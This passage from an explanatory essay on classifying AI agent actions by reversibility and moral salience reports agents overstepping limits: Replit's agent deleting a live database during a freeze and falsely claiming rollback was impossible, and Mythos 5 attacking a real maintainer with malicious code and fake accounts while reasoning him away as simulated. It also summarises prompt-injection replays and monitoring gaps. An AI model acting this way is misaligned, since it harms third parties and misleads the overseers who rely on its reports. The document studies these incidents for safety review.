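penalty = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states if everything else is ignored. All eight are reachable while every vase is intact. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875.

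So the measure does give a larger penalty for breaking several vases than for breaking one, but each additional vase adds less. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking one is still 0.5, and the penalty for breaking all hundred is just under 1. Most people would think the second far more than twice as bad. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the states that people value, which would help, though somebody then has to choose the weights. They also acknowledge that the exact measure is too slow to compute for anything much more complex than the small grid worlds in their experiments.

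R is also harder to apply when an act affects someone other than the agent, because it depends on what the agent can reach. An assistant with administrator access might be able to restore any booking in the system, but a passenger who lost her seat cannot restore hers. Whether the act was reversible for her depends on her own access, or on how readily someone with administrator access will help.

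### Three conditions and five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify changes partly by who can undo them. They set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever is to undo the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log might meet only the first requirement.

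Their five classes follow from these requirements. The airline examples in the last column are illustrations and not theirs.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy for the agent | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone | Reading a fare rule |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | Changing a seat preference after saving the old one |
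| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Cancelling a ticket that she can rebook for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Cancelling a ticket that only airline staff can reinstate |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Sending her itinerary to a stranger |

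R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords and the availability of a service, whether or not recovery is difficult. The classes don't measure harm, since an irreversible action may matter to nobody and a compensable one can hurt people badly before the compensation arrives.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 (read-only), 21.5% in R4 (irreversible) and 16.4% in the three classes in between. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 are in R4. They classified each tool by the broadest thing it can do, so a database tool that usually makes small corrections can still count as irreversible. The figures don't measure how often agents use the tools.

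The labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI help, and many changed under review. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI system's suggested ratings in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The registry listed 31 tools as exactly restorable (R1), and Sufi rated 30 of them as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Those facts depend on the deployment, and a tool's description rarely includes them. One coauthor's review can't settle which labels are right, but reviewers should be slow to accept an R1 label.

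### Labels that come with the tools

MCP already lets the people who publish a tool attach four yes-or-no hints to it. These cover whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive rather than only additive, whether a program can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). By default, a tool without hints is treated as one that writes, may destroy, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

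Nothing forces the hints to be true. A publisher could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway, so the standard requires programs to distrust hints from any server they don't already trust. While the feature was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a program could use a flag it couldn't trust. The blog recommends using hints for things like confirmation prompts and relying on sandboxes and network controls for real guarantees.

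Even accurate hints leave out most of what a reviewer needs, including the inverse action, who may perform it, its cost and its deadline. Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their classes as closely as they could. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, closed-world destructive tools R3 and closed-world additive tools R1. No combination of hints gives R2. Adding a checked bag to a booking is additive, so it would be classed as R1, exactly restorable, even if the fee is non-refundable.

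This translation could be compared with the registry's labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 of them (24.5%), with the hints giving the higher class in 85 cases and the lower in 33. For 20 tools, an agent following the hints would have gone ahead where the registry required approval, and for 41 it would have asked for approval that the registry did not require. The hints marked ten tools as read-only that the registry put in R4. If the registry is right, those are the worst errors, because a read-only hint is meant to let an agent skip confirmation. But the registry is only a draft, so the comparison shows how much the two sets of labels disagree, not how often the hints are wrong.

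### Replaying recorded attacks

To see what difference their classes might make, Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. About half came from τ²-Bench, the customer-service test that includes an airline. The others came from AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. AgentDojo's developers had planted such instructions in 949 of the runs.

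The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They then worked out which calls various rules would have held for approval. Their own rule, the session guard, adds a condition to the five classes. Once an agent has read any data, a call that could send information to an unapproved destination is classed as R4.

| Rule for asking a person | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
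|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard held all 29 with only nine extra requests, but the last row shows that all 11 additional catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. All 11 occurred in AgentDojo's imitation of the messaging service Slack. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the guard does no better than a rule that asks about every write. In the 200 airline runs, the two rules made 332 requests each. The replay therefore supports watching for leaks through apparently harmless reading, but it gives little reason to think that the finer grades of reversibility caught anything.

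Waghmare and Sufi didn't rerun any agent, so they can't tell what the model would have done after a refusal. They left out 18 successful attacks because they couldn't link them to a particular action. They don't claim that the guard prevents every attack or reduces harm in real use. Holding a call for approval also doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped, since Anthropic's paid testers approved many dangerous commands.

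A stricter policy is to block hard-to-undo calls outright, but this can lower task performance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score each call from 0 to 1 by how well a known sequence of steps would reverse it, with the weakest step setting the overall score. A compensable step loses part of its score, for instance because of a cancellation fee. Their system refuses any call that scores below 0.80. On τ²-Bench's airline tasks, this raised the average task score of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18. The two strongest did worse, with one falling from 0.66 to 0.54. Across the benchmark's three domains, scores rose in only eight of 18 model-domain combinations. A likely reason is that a good agent's irreversible calls are often the ones the customer wanted. Kang and colleagues point out that task scores don't measure prevented harm, so blocking may still have been worthwhile in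 some cases where scores fell.

### Restoring a file can destroy a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested the common assumption that a saved copy makes a change reversible. They had an agent edit a file, sometimes let a second person edit it afterwards, and then tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways.

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
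|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| To a different paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Stops and leaves the file alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| To the same line | Colleague's work lost | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Each case gave the same result on all four versions of the file. Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its original state, which is all the planning definition requires, but it also erased work a colleague had since done. The same happened with a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state, without the new row. In Git, a system programmers use to track versions, the undo command removed a colleague's later contribution from the current version and left the agent's in place.

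The airline has the same problem if the assistant cancels a booking by mistake at ten o'clock and an employee adds a wheelchair request to the passenger's record at eleven. Restoring the record to its 9.59 state brings back the booking but deletes the wheelchair request. A reviewer should check that the mistake has been undone and that everything people did since is still there. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that handles this sensibly. If a colleague changes a shared document while the agent is working, the interface marks the conflict and asks the user to resolve it.

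The assistant's notes may also need correcting. If they still list the booking as cancelled after staff have reinstated it, the assistant could offer the passenger a refund or leave her out of a rebooking. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had concentrated much more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

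Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on details that the tool's name doesn't suggest, so "close tab" can't be classed as always reversible or always irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor did not come back in any of the three. They tested Safari by a different method, so the browser may not be the only cause of the difference.

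### What Replit's agent claimed about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing an AI agent from Replit that builds and runs applications. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback wouldn't work in this case.

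The rollback worked. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post saying that Replit had wrongly told him all versions of the database were gone. Fortune also reports that he recovered the data himself, but does not report whether anyone checked that every record had come back.

The false claim that the data could not be recovered persisted after it was corrected. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries, refers to "permanent data loss". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin could not roll back, but also that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. Lemkin's own account is better evidence than either, because he restored the data himself.

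By the three requirements, the deletion was probably close to R1. The prior state existed and Lemkin could restore it himself, but he couldn't have known this from the agent's answer. If he had believed the answer and spent a week rebuilding the database by hand, a later restore might have wiped out that work. An agent's statement about whether its own act is reversible is advice, and anyone who relies on it should first try the undo on a copy.

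### Undo windows

Most undo features work only for a limited time. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each live database for seven days by default. Customers can shorten this to six hours or turn it off, and some plans allow 28 days. Only people with permission to edit the database can restore it. After a restore, which replaces the live data, they can go further back but not forward again. Lengthening the period later doesn't recover history that has already expired.

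The time limit for undoing a deletion can also depend on how the data was deleted. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. Its hosting company, Railway, gave anyone who deleted data through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the same deletion through the programming interface, which agents use, took effect immediately, with no option to undo it. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

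Railway nevertheless recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full, and has since applied the 48-hour period to deletions made through the programming interface. So PocketOS could recover its data only if Railway chose to help, which would make the deletion R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. The policy change also supports Zhai and colleagues' point that better tools, not better models, make agents' mistakes easier to undo.

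A window for undoing a mistake is useful only if someone notices the mistake before the window closes. Suppose 70% of passengers whose bookings the assistant wrongly cancels find out within a day, 20% later that week and 10% at the airport. With a 24-hour window, 30% of them would find out too late to reverse the cancellation. Similarly, if a deletion happens on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, a 48-hour window will already have closed. A reviewer should compare the length of the window with how long people take to notice mistakes.

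With invented terms for the airline, the answers might look like this:

| Change | Who can undo it | Until when | What the undo leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat preference altered, old value saved | The passenger | Check-in | Nothing |
| Flexible ticket cancelled | The passenger, by rebooking | The flight fills up | Any rise in the fare |
| Discount ticket cancelled | Airline staff only | Someone else buys the seat | A fee and an hour on the phone |
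| Itinerary emailed to the wrong person | Nobody | Never possible | The recipient knows her plans |

### Disclosure

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message. Which classification fits depends on whether the email gave the recipient false information or revealed something true and private. If the assistant emails a passenger's sister the wrong arrival time, a correction fixes the mistake as long as she reads it before leaving for the airport. If it sends her a diagnosis that the passenger had kept private, a second message can't make her forget it.

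Many ordinary changes also notify somebody. For example, cancelling a booking may automatically email everyone travelling on it. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these incidental notices and classify the action by whether the change itself is recoverable, but they concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance. It is safer for a reviewer to record the notice as a separate effect, because staff can reinstate a passenger's flight, but her travelling companion may already have learned from the email that she was thinking of pulling out.

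A disclosure can do harm even if it is deleted quickly. If the assistant posts an itinerary on a public page and removes it ten seconds later, the third requirement holds only if nobody saw it in that time. A visitor log might show whether anyone did, but without one, the reviewer should assume that somebody saw it. Sending information is therefore the least reversible thing many assistants do, including those that never alter a record.

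### When waiting is the irreversible choice

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a precise reason to hesitate before doing anything that is hard to undo. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development is permanent. They showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should count the lost chance to use later information against developing.

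The same reasoning applies to the passenger's ticket. On Wednesday there is an even chance that she can fly on Friday, and she will find out on Thursday. The trip is worth £300 to her if she can go and nothing if she can't. Cancelling brings a refund of £200, which is more than the £150 that keeping the ticket regardless is worth on average. If the refund is available until Thursday night, she can wait and cancel only if she can't fly, which is worth 0.5 × £300 + 0.5 × £200, or £250. An assistant that cancels on Wednesday therefore costs her £50 of option value, even though she gets her full refund.

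Now suppose the refund expires at midnight on Wednesday. Waiting is then worth only £150, while cancelling is still worth £200, so a harness that holds the cancellation for approval while the passenger sleeps costs her £50 on average. Waiting closes off an option just as cancelling does, because the refund is lost for good at midnight even if nobody acts. A rule that an agent should always stop and ask before an irreversible step assumes that stopping is safe, which is false here.

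Krakovna and colleagues ran into the same problem when choosing a baseline. The one they prefer compares each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats closes off no options that a crash wouldn't, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they found no general way to specify such a default for every task.

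Rashid's criteria apply to outputs, so an assistant that stays silent hasn't acted under them. But "Leave it with me until tomorrow" is an output, and if it leads the passenger to miss the deadline, it has lost her the refund, just as a bad cancellation would have lost her the seat. The reviewer should therefore record both what a call made impossible and what would have become impossible without it. If the assistant cancels at 11.55 p.m. without waiting for her "yes", she loses her seat on Friday's flight, but she would have lost £200 if it had waited another five minutes.

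## Moral salience: does the effect matter to anyone?

An AI assistant clearing out a clinic's old files might send the same delete command twice. The first command removes a duplicate holiday photo from a staff album. The second removes a scanned letter that is the only record of a patient's penicillin allergy. Both commands use the same tool and permissions, and each contains little more than a file number.

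Rashid's first three criteria barely separate the two calls. Both change something outside the system, and the assistant chose both files itself. Deleting the photo is easier to repair because staff can copy it again from the original, but this difference disappears if the photo is instead the only copy of a blurred picture of a ceiling. Even then, only the loss of the letter could kill someone.

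For the fourth criterion, moral salience, Rashid asks whether an effect matters for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust. Nearly any change passes this test. Deleting a photo, for example, frees some storage, which is a resource. A reviewer therefore needs a way to judge how much an effect matters, and philosophy and business ethics both offer some help.

### Noticing before judging

The philosopher Barbara Herman wrote about "rules of moral salience" in her essays on Kant's ethics, collected in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993). In Kant's best-known test, people ask whether everyone could act on the principle they are acting on. Herman pointed out that the test can assess only the principle someone brings to it. "I will delete files nobody needs, to free up space" passes easily, but "I will delete the only warning that could stop a doctor from giving this patient penicillin"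 doesn't. Someone who hasn't noticed that the file is that warning will test the first principle and find nothing wrong.

Herman holds that people learn rules of moral salience as part of their upbringing. These rules pick out features of a situation that call for moral thought, such as a risk of injury, but don't determine what to do about them. In another essay in the book, Herman imagines a kindly person who sees somebody struggling with a heavy load, late at night, at the back door of an art museum, and feels moved to help. Herman used the case to argue that someone moved by sympathy alone isn't concerned with whether an action is right. An assistant trained to be helpful could similarly help with a task without considering whether doing so is right.

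A reviewer can use Herman's distinction to look for two failures that people can also make. The assistant may not notice that the letter concerns someone's safety, or it may notice and delete the letter anyway. Better information about the file could prevent the first failure, but preventing the second requires something that blocks the delete call.

### Six questions about an effect

In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that moral issues differ in "moral intensity". He wanted to explain why people in organisations recognise and act on some moral issues but overlook others. The table below lists the six components of moral intensity as questions and applies them to the clinic's two deletions.

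| Component | Question | Duplicate photo | Only record of the allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | How much could people lose in total? | Nothing | The patient's life |
| Social consensus | Would most people agree that this is wrong? | No | Yes |
| Probability of effect | How likely is the harm? | Close to zero | Low in any one year, but it adds up |
| Temporal immediacy | How soon would the harm come? | Never | At her next infection, or years later |
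| Proximity | How close does whoever decides feel to the people who would suffer? | The album belongs to colleagues | Her doctor knows her, but a records contractor doesn't |
| Concentration of effect | Does the harm fall on a few people or spread over many? | No harm to spread | One person bears all of it |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the patient has a 20% chance over the next five years of an infection that doctors usually treat with penicillin, that in a third of such cases nobody asks about allergies and she doesn't mention hers, and that one in 20 allergic patients who take the drug reacts severely. The chance that deleting her letter leads to a severe reaction is then 0.2 × 1/3 × 1/20, or one in 300. At that rate, an assistant that deleted 3,000 such letters would cause about ten severe reactions.

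Scoring each component and adding up the results can rank a rude email above a potentially fatal deletion, which is clearly wrong. On a scale of 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high, deleting the allergy letter might get 2 for magnitude, 2 for consensus, 1 for probability, 0 for immediacy, 0 for proximity (if a contractor runs the clean-up) and 2 for concentration, a total of 7. A rude email from the assistant to the user's closest colleague might get 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 in the same order, a total of 10.

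Jones offered no such formula. Adding up his components fails because some of them describe what makes people respond to a harm, which can differ from how bad the harm is. Delay and distance make the patient's danger easier to ignore but do not reduce it. A reviewer should rate the effect mainly by magnitude and probability, and treat low immediacy or proximity as a warning that the decision-maker is likely to underrate it.

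### Small losses for many people

Concentration needs particular care. In Jones's example, a company could change its warranty policy to deny cover either to ten people with claims of $10,000 each or to 10,000 people with claims of $10 each. Both changes cost customers $100,000, but Jones considers the first more intense because the loss is more concentrated. That may well describe how people react, but a reviewer who judges this way will tend to overlook small, widespread losses.

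Suppose the airline's assistant adds a £2 seat fee that nobody asked for to 500,000 bookings. Passengers lose £1 million in total, but few will complain because each loses only £2. The loss could also fall outside European data protection law's test of legal or "similarly significant" effects on an individual, because the effect on each passenger is so small.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more extreme version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

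When assessing an assistant, the reviewer rates the practice as well as the single output, estimating how often the same rule or tool will produce the same effect and judging the total. One £2 charge is minor, but adding it to every booking is not. The harness can apply the same approach by limiting how much the assistant may charge in a day without review. This would catch the repeated fees, whereas a limit on each charge would let them all through.

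Multiplying a small loss by the number of people affected can also exaggerate the harm. A million people who each wait one extra second lose about eleven and a half days between them, but it's far from obvious that this is as bad as one person losing that much time. Money adds up across people more convincingly than brief annoyance does, so the reviewer has to consider the kind of loss before multiplying.

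### Is the criterion circular?

An effect can matter whether or not somebody or something acted to cause it. If the clinic loses the letter recording a patient's allergy, the patient is in the same danger whether the assistant deleted it, a clerk shredded it or a burst pipe soaked the only copy. It is therefore not circular to ask whether an effect matters when deciding if an output counts as an act. A reviewer can rate the loss first and classify its cause afterwards. That order is also safer, because a reviewer who has already classified the output as a mere suggestion has a reason to play down its effects.

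Some effects seem to matter mainly because of how they came about. If the assistant writes to a bereaved family in the name of a doctor who never saw the letter, the family would object even if the wording were faultless. Many effects on trust are like this. The reviewer can still describe the effect without calling the output an act. The family falsely believe that a doctor wrote to them, and the reviewer can decide separately whether that false belief matters.

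A related criticism is harder to answer. Deleting the holiday photo also seems to be an act, even if it's unimportant. Telling a doctor about the allergy is very important, but the assistant's output is still advice. Moral salience therefore can't separate advice from action by itself, though it may be better at showing which acts need scrutiny.

### Who decides what matters

Designers usually decide in advance which effects matter, often before the affected records exist. For example, they might forbid an assistant to delete medical records. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) argue that such rules will always leave gaps. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. It is unclear whether the ban covers a scanned letter in a folder named "misc", or a text message in which a patient mentions that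 a tablet gave her hives. A more detailed rule would also need interpreting.

Badea and Artus take an example from American football, where players invented the "flying wedge". The whole team linked arms and charged down the field in a V. No rule forbade this, but the game's authorities outlawed it because it was dangerous and turned a game of skill into a contest of brute strength, although the rules didn't mention skill. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued skill until the wedge threatened it. They also argue that the risk from unwelcome interpretations grows with a machine's power to affect the world. On that view, a list that was good enough for an assistant that only answered questions needs to be reviewed once the assistant can delete files.

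Philosophers disagree about whether noticing moral features depends on rules. Tsu calls those who think it does generalists and those who think it doesn't particularists, and offers a limited defence of particularism. A reviewer can use Jones's six questions without taking a side, as long as the questions serve as prompts and not as a formula. *Ethics as attention to context* recommends a similar role for guidance on AI ethics, which should help people identify the right course from within their own situation.

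The clinic, as deployer, knows more than the designer about what its folders contain, but it also pays for every review, which gives it a reason to rate effects as minor. The staff member who asked for the clean-up knows which photos are worthless but may not know that one file concerns a stranger's health. The patient could best explain what losing the record would mean to her, but nobody is likely to ask her beforehand.

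A workable division, which isn't part of Rashid's account, lets users decide how much an effect on themselves matters. For effects on other people, anyone involved can raise the rating, but nobody who gains from a lower rating can lower it alone. The clinic should also use patients' complaints to revise the designer's list, because people outside the clinic may care about things nobody inside it considered.

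People will still disagree about what matters. If an airline's AI assistant replaces a passenger's kosher meal with a standard one, catering staff may think the change is trivial, while the passenger may have to choose between breaking a religious rule and going eleven hours without food. The criterion requires only that the change matter to her, and the reviewer can see that it does without sharing her religion.

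Moral disagreement is often a sign that something is at stake. People on opposite sides of the debate over assisted dying, for example, agree that it matters. A divided public is a reason for a reviewer to rate the effect higher, since an assistant that acts without asking would settle a disputed question for other people. Jones, by contrast, expected weak consensus to lower an issue's moral intensity, because people who are unsure what is right find it harder to act well.

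This reply doesn't work when people disagree about whose interests count. Some people think a pest-control system that kills a nest of ants has done nothing of moral importance, and others think it has harmed thousands of creatures. No rating is neutral between these views, so the reviewer can only record which view the rating is based on, so that someone who rejects that view can rate the effect differently.

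### Whether models notice the stakes

Letting the model judge what matters would be convenient, because it is present for every outgoing call and may be the only party that has read the letter. The best recent evidence on whether it can make that judgment comes from a cybersecurity test that went wrong.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026)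 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

At first it was unclear whether the model had failed to notice the stakes or had noticed them and carried on. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI researchers who were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI released *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that question.

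The researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could affect anyone. On long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of its earlier progress. The researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

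With about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked frequently in conditions where they answered that attacking would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 didn't. But the size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for only three models, all of them Anthropic's.

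A direct question also prompts the model to consider something it might not have noticed on its own. Without that prompt, models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. They may still have considered harm in the other runs, because written reasoning is an incomplete record. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20% of the time.

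### Reasoning towards the convenient answer

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI system too. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 gave more than any other model in the comparison.

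All of the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would presumably have gone both ways. As Mythos 5 continued with the task, it also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think it probably favours finishing the assigned task, but they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

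Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about separate incidents involving its models. It identified "biased reasoning" about whether the internet was real and "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's conduct in the AISI test as severe overreach and dishonesty.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined which considerations appeared in its reasoning when it stopped short of doing so.

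| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
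| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a model considers moral stakes.

The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because their reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because its reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. All the scenarios concerned cybersecurity, so the rates are no basis for predicting how often a clinic's assistant would delete a letter it had recognised as important.

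Tests in other settings gave similar results, however. Cartagena and Teixeira describe ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break rules when under pressure to meet performance targets. In a separate evaluation, models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases. That is the highest rate, not the typical one, but it shows that a model can often identify a violation and commit it anyway. Another, text-only benchmark found mismatches between models' words and deeds more than 30% of the time. These gaps resemble the cases in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden call.

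A reviewer shouldn't accept a model's own account of the stakes without checking it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look acceptable. The errors they found all made the stakes look lower, so it makes sense to let a model raise a rating but never lower one. The harness can hold the deletion if the clinic's assistant flags the letter as important, but if the assistant concludes that the letter is only test data, somebody should open it and check.

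## Combining the four answers into a verdict

After scoring an output on all four criteria, a reviewer still has to decide whether it was advice or an act, and the output may meet some criteria but not others. For example, the airline's rule that released 300 seats had a large effect but involved no choice. Rashid calls his proposal a "threshold account", and his conclusion in *When the Machine Starts to Act* depends on whether "the answer to these questions is yes". The most natural reading is that an output counts as an act only if it meets all four criteria.

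The reviewer has at least three alternatives. She could average the scores, report them side by side without a total, or let causal efficacy alone settle whether there was an act. In the third case, she would use the other criteria to judge how grave the act was and who should answer for it.

### Five cases under four rules

The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1. In a real review, they would come from the tests described for each criterion.

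| Case | Efficacy | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot states a refund rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| An agent renames a versioned private file | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An agent cancels a booking unasked | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A fixed rule cuts a frail person's heating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A bank nearly always follows a credit score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

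The file is versioned, so its owner can restore the old name. The energy company can turn the heating back on for the customer who missed a payment, but it can't undo the harm a cold night did to her health. In the last case, the bank's loan officers may overrule the score but rarely do.

The rules that produce a verdict give these results with a pass mark of 0.5. Only the gate uses gravity, which is irreversibility multiplied by salience.

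| Case | All four must pass | Average | Gate on efficacy | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | Advice | Advice (0.225) | Advice | n/a |
| Renamed file | Advice | Advice (0.45) | Act | 0.01 |
| Cancelled booking | Act | Act (0.75) | Act | 0.36 |
| Heating cut | Advice | Act (0.65) | Act | 0.63 |
| Credit score | Advice | Act (0.575) | Act | 0.45 |

If an output must pass every criterion to count as an act, its lowest score decides the verdict. The heating cut's lowest score is 0.1, for autonomy, and the refund rule's is 0.1, for efficacy, so both count as advice. The heating cut gets this verdict even though it informed nobody and recommended nothing.

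This rule can also remove the requirement for a safeguard once the safeguard is in place. Suppose the airline starts letting passengers reinstate a cancelled booking free of charge within a day, and irreversibility falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The cancellation no longer passes all four tests, so it counts as advice, even though the assistant still cancelled the booking. Reversibility is one of the safeguards that Rashid wants for acts, so the airline no longer has to provide it. But if the airline removes it, the cancellation becomes an act again. A reviewer can avoid this loop by scoring irreversibility as it would be without the safeguard.

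Averaging handles the heating cut better, but it lets a high score on one criterion offset a very low score on another. Suppose an assistant gives a patient careful advice about an operation, with sources and every alternative, and the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.525, so the advice counts as an act only because surgery is permanent and important. Renaming the file averages 0.45, so it counts as advice, even though the agent changed the file and didn't advise anyone.

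Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each AI agent a level on each of their four dimensions, but no total. They rate a Waymo car higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on autonomy and efficacy, equal on goal complexity, and lower on generality, but they don't rank the two overall. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, by which he means the ability to act for reasons. He also gives no total, but he says one system has more agency than another if the first is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some.

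These profiles describe whole systems, but a reviewer can compare outputs in the same way. Only three of the ten pairs among the five cases can be ranked. Cancelling the booking ranks above renaming the file and above stating the refund rule, and the credit score also ranks above the refund rule. The heating cut doesn't rank above the refund rule, because it scores slightly lower on autonomy. Profiles are therefore a good record of how two cases differ, but a reviewer with a thousand outputs queued can't use them to decide which to open first.

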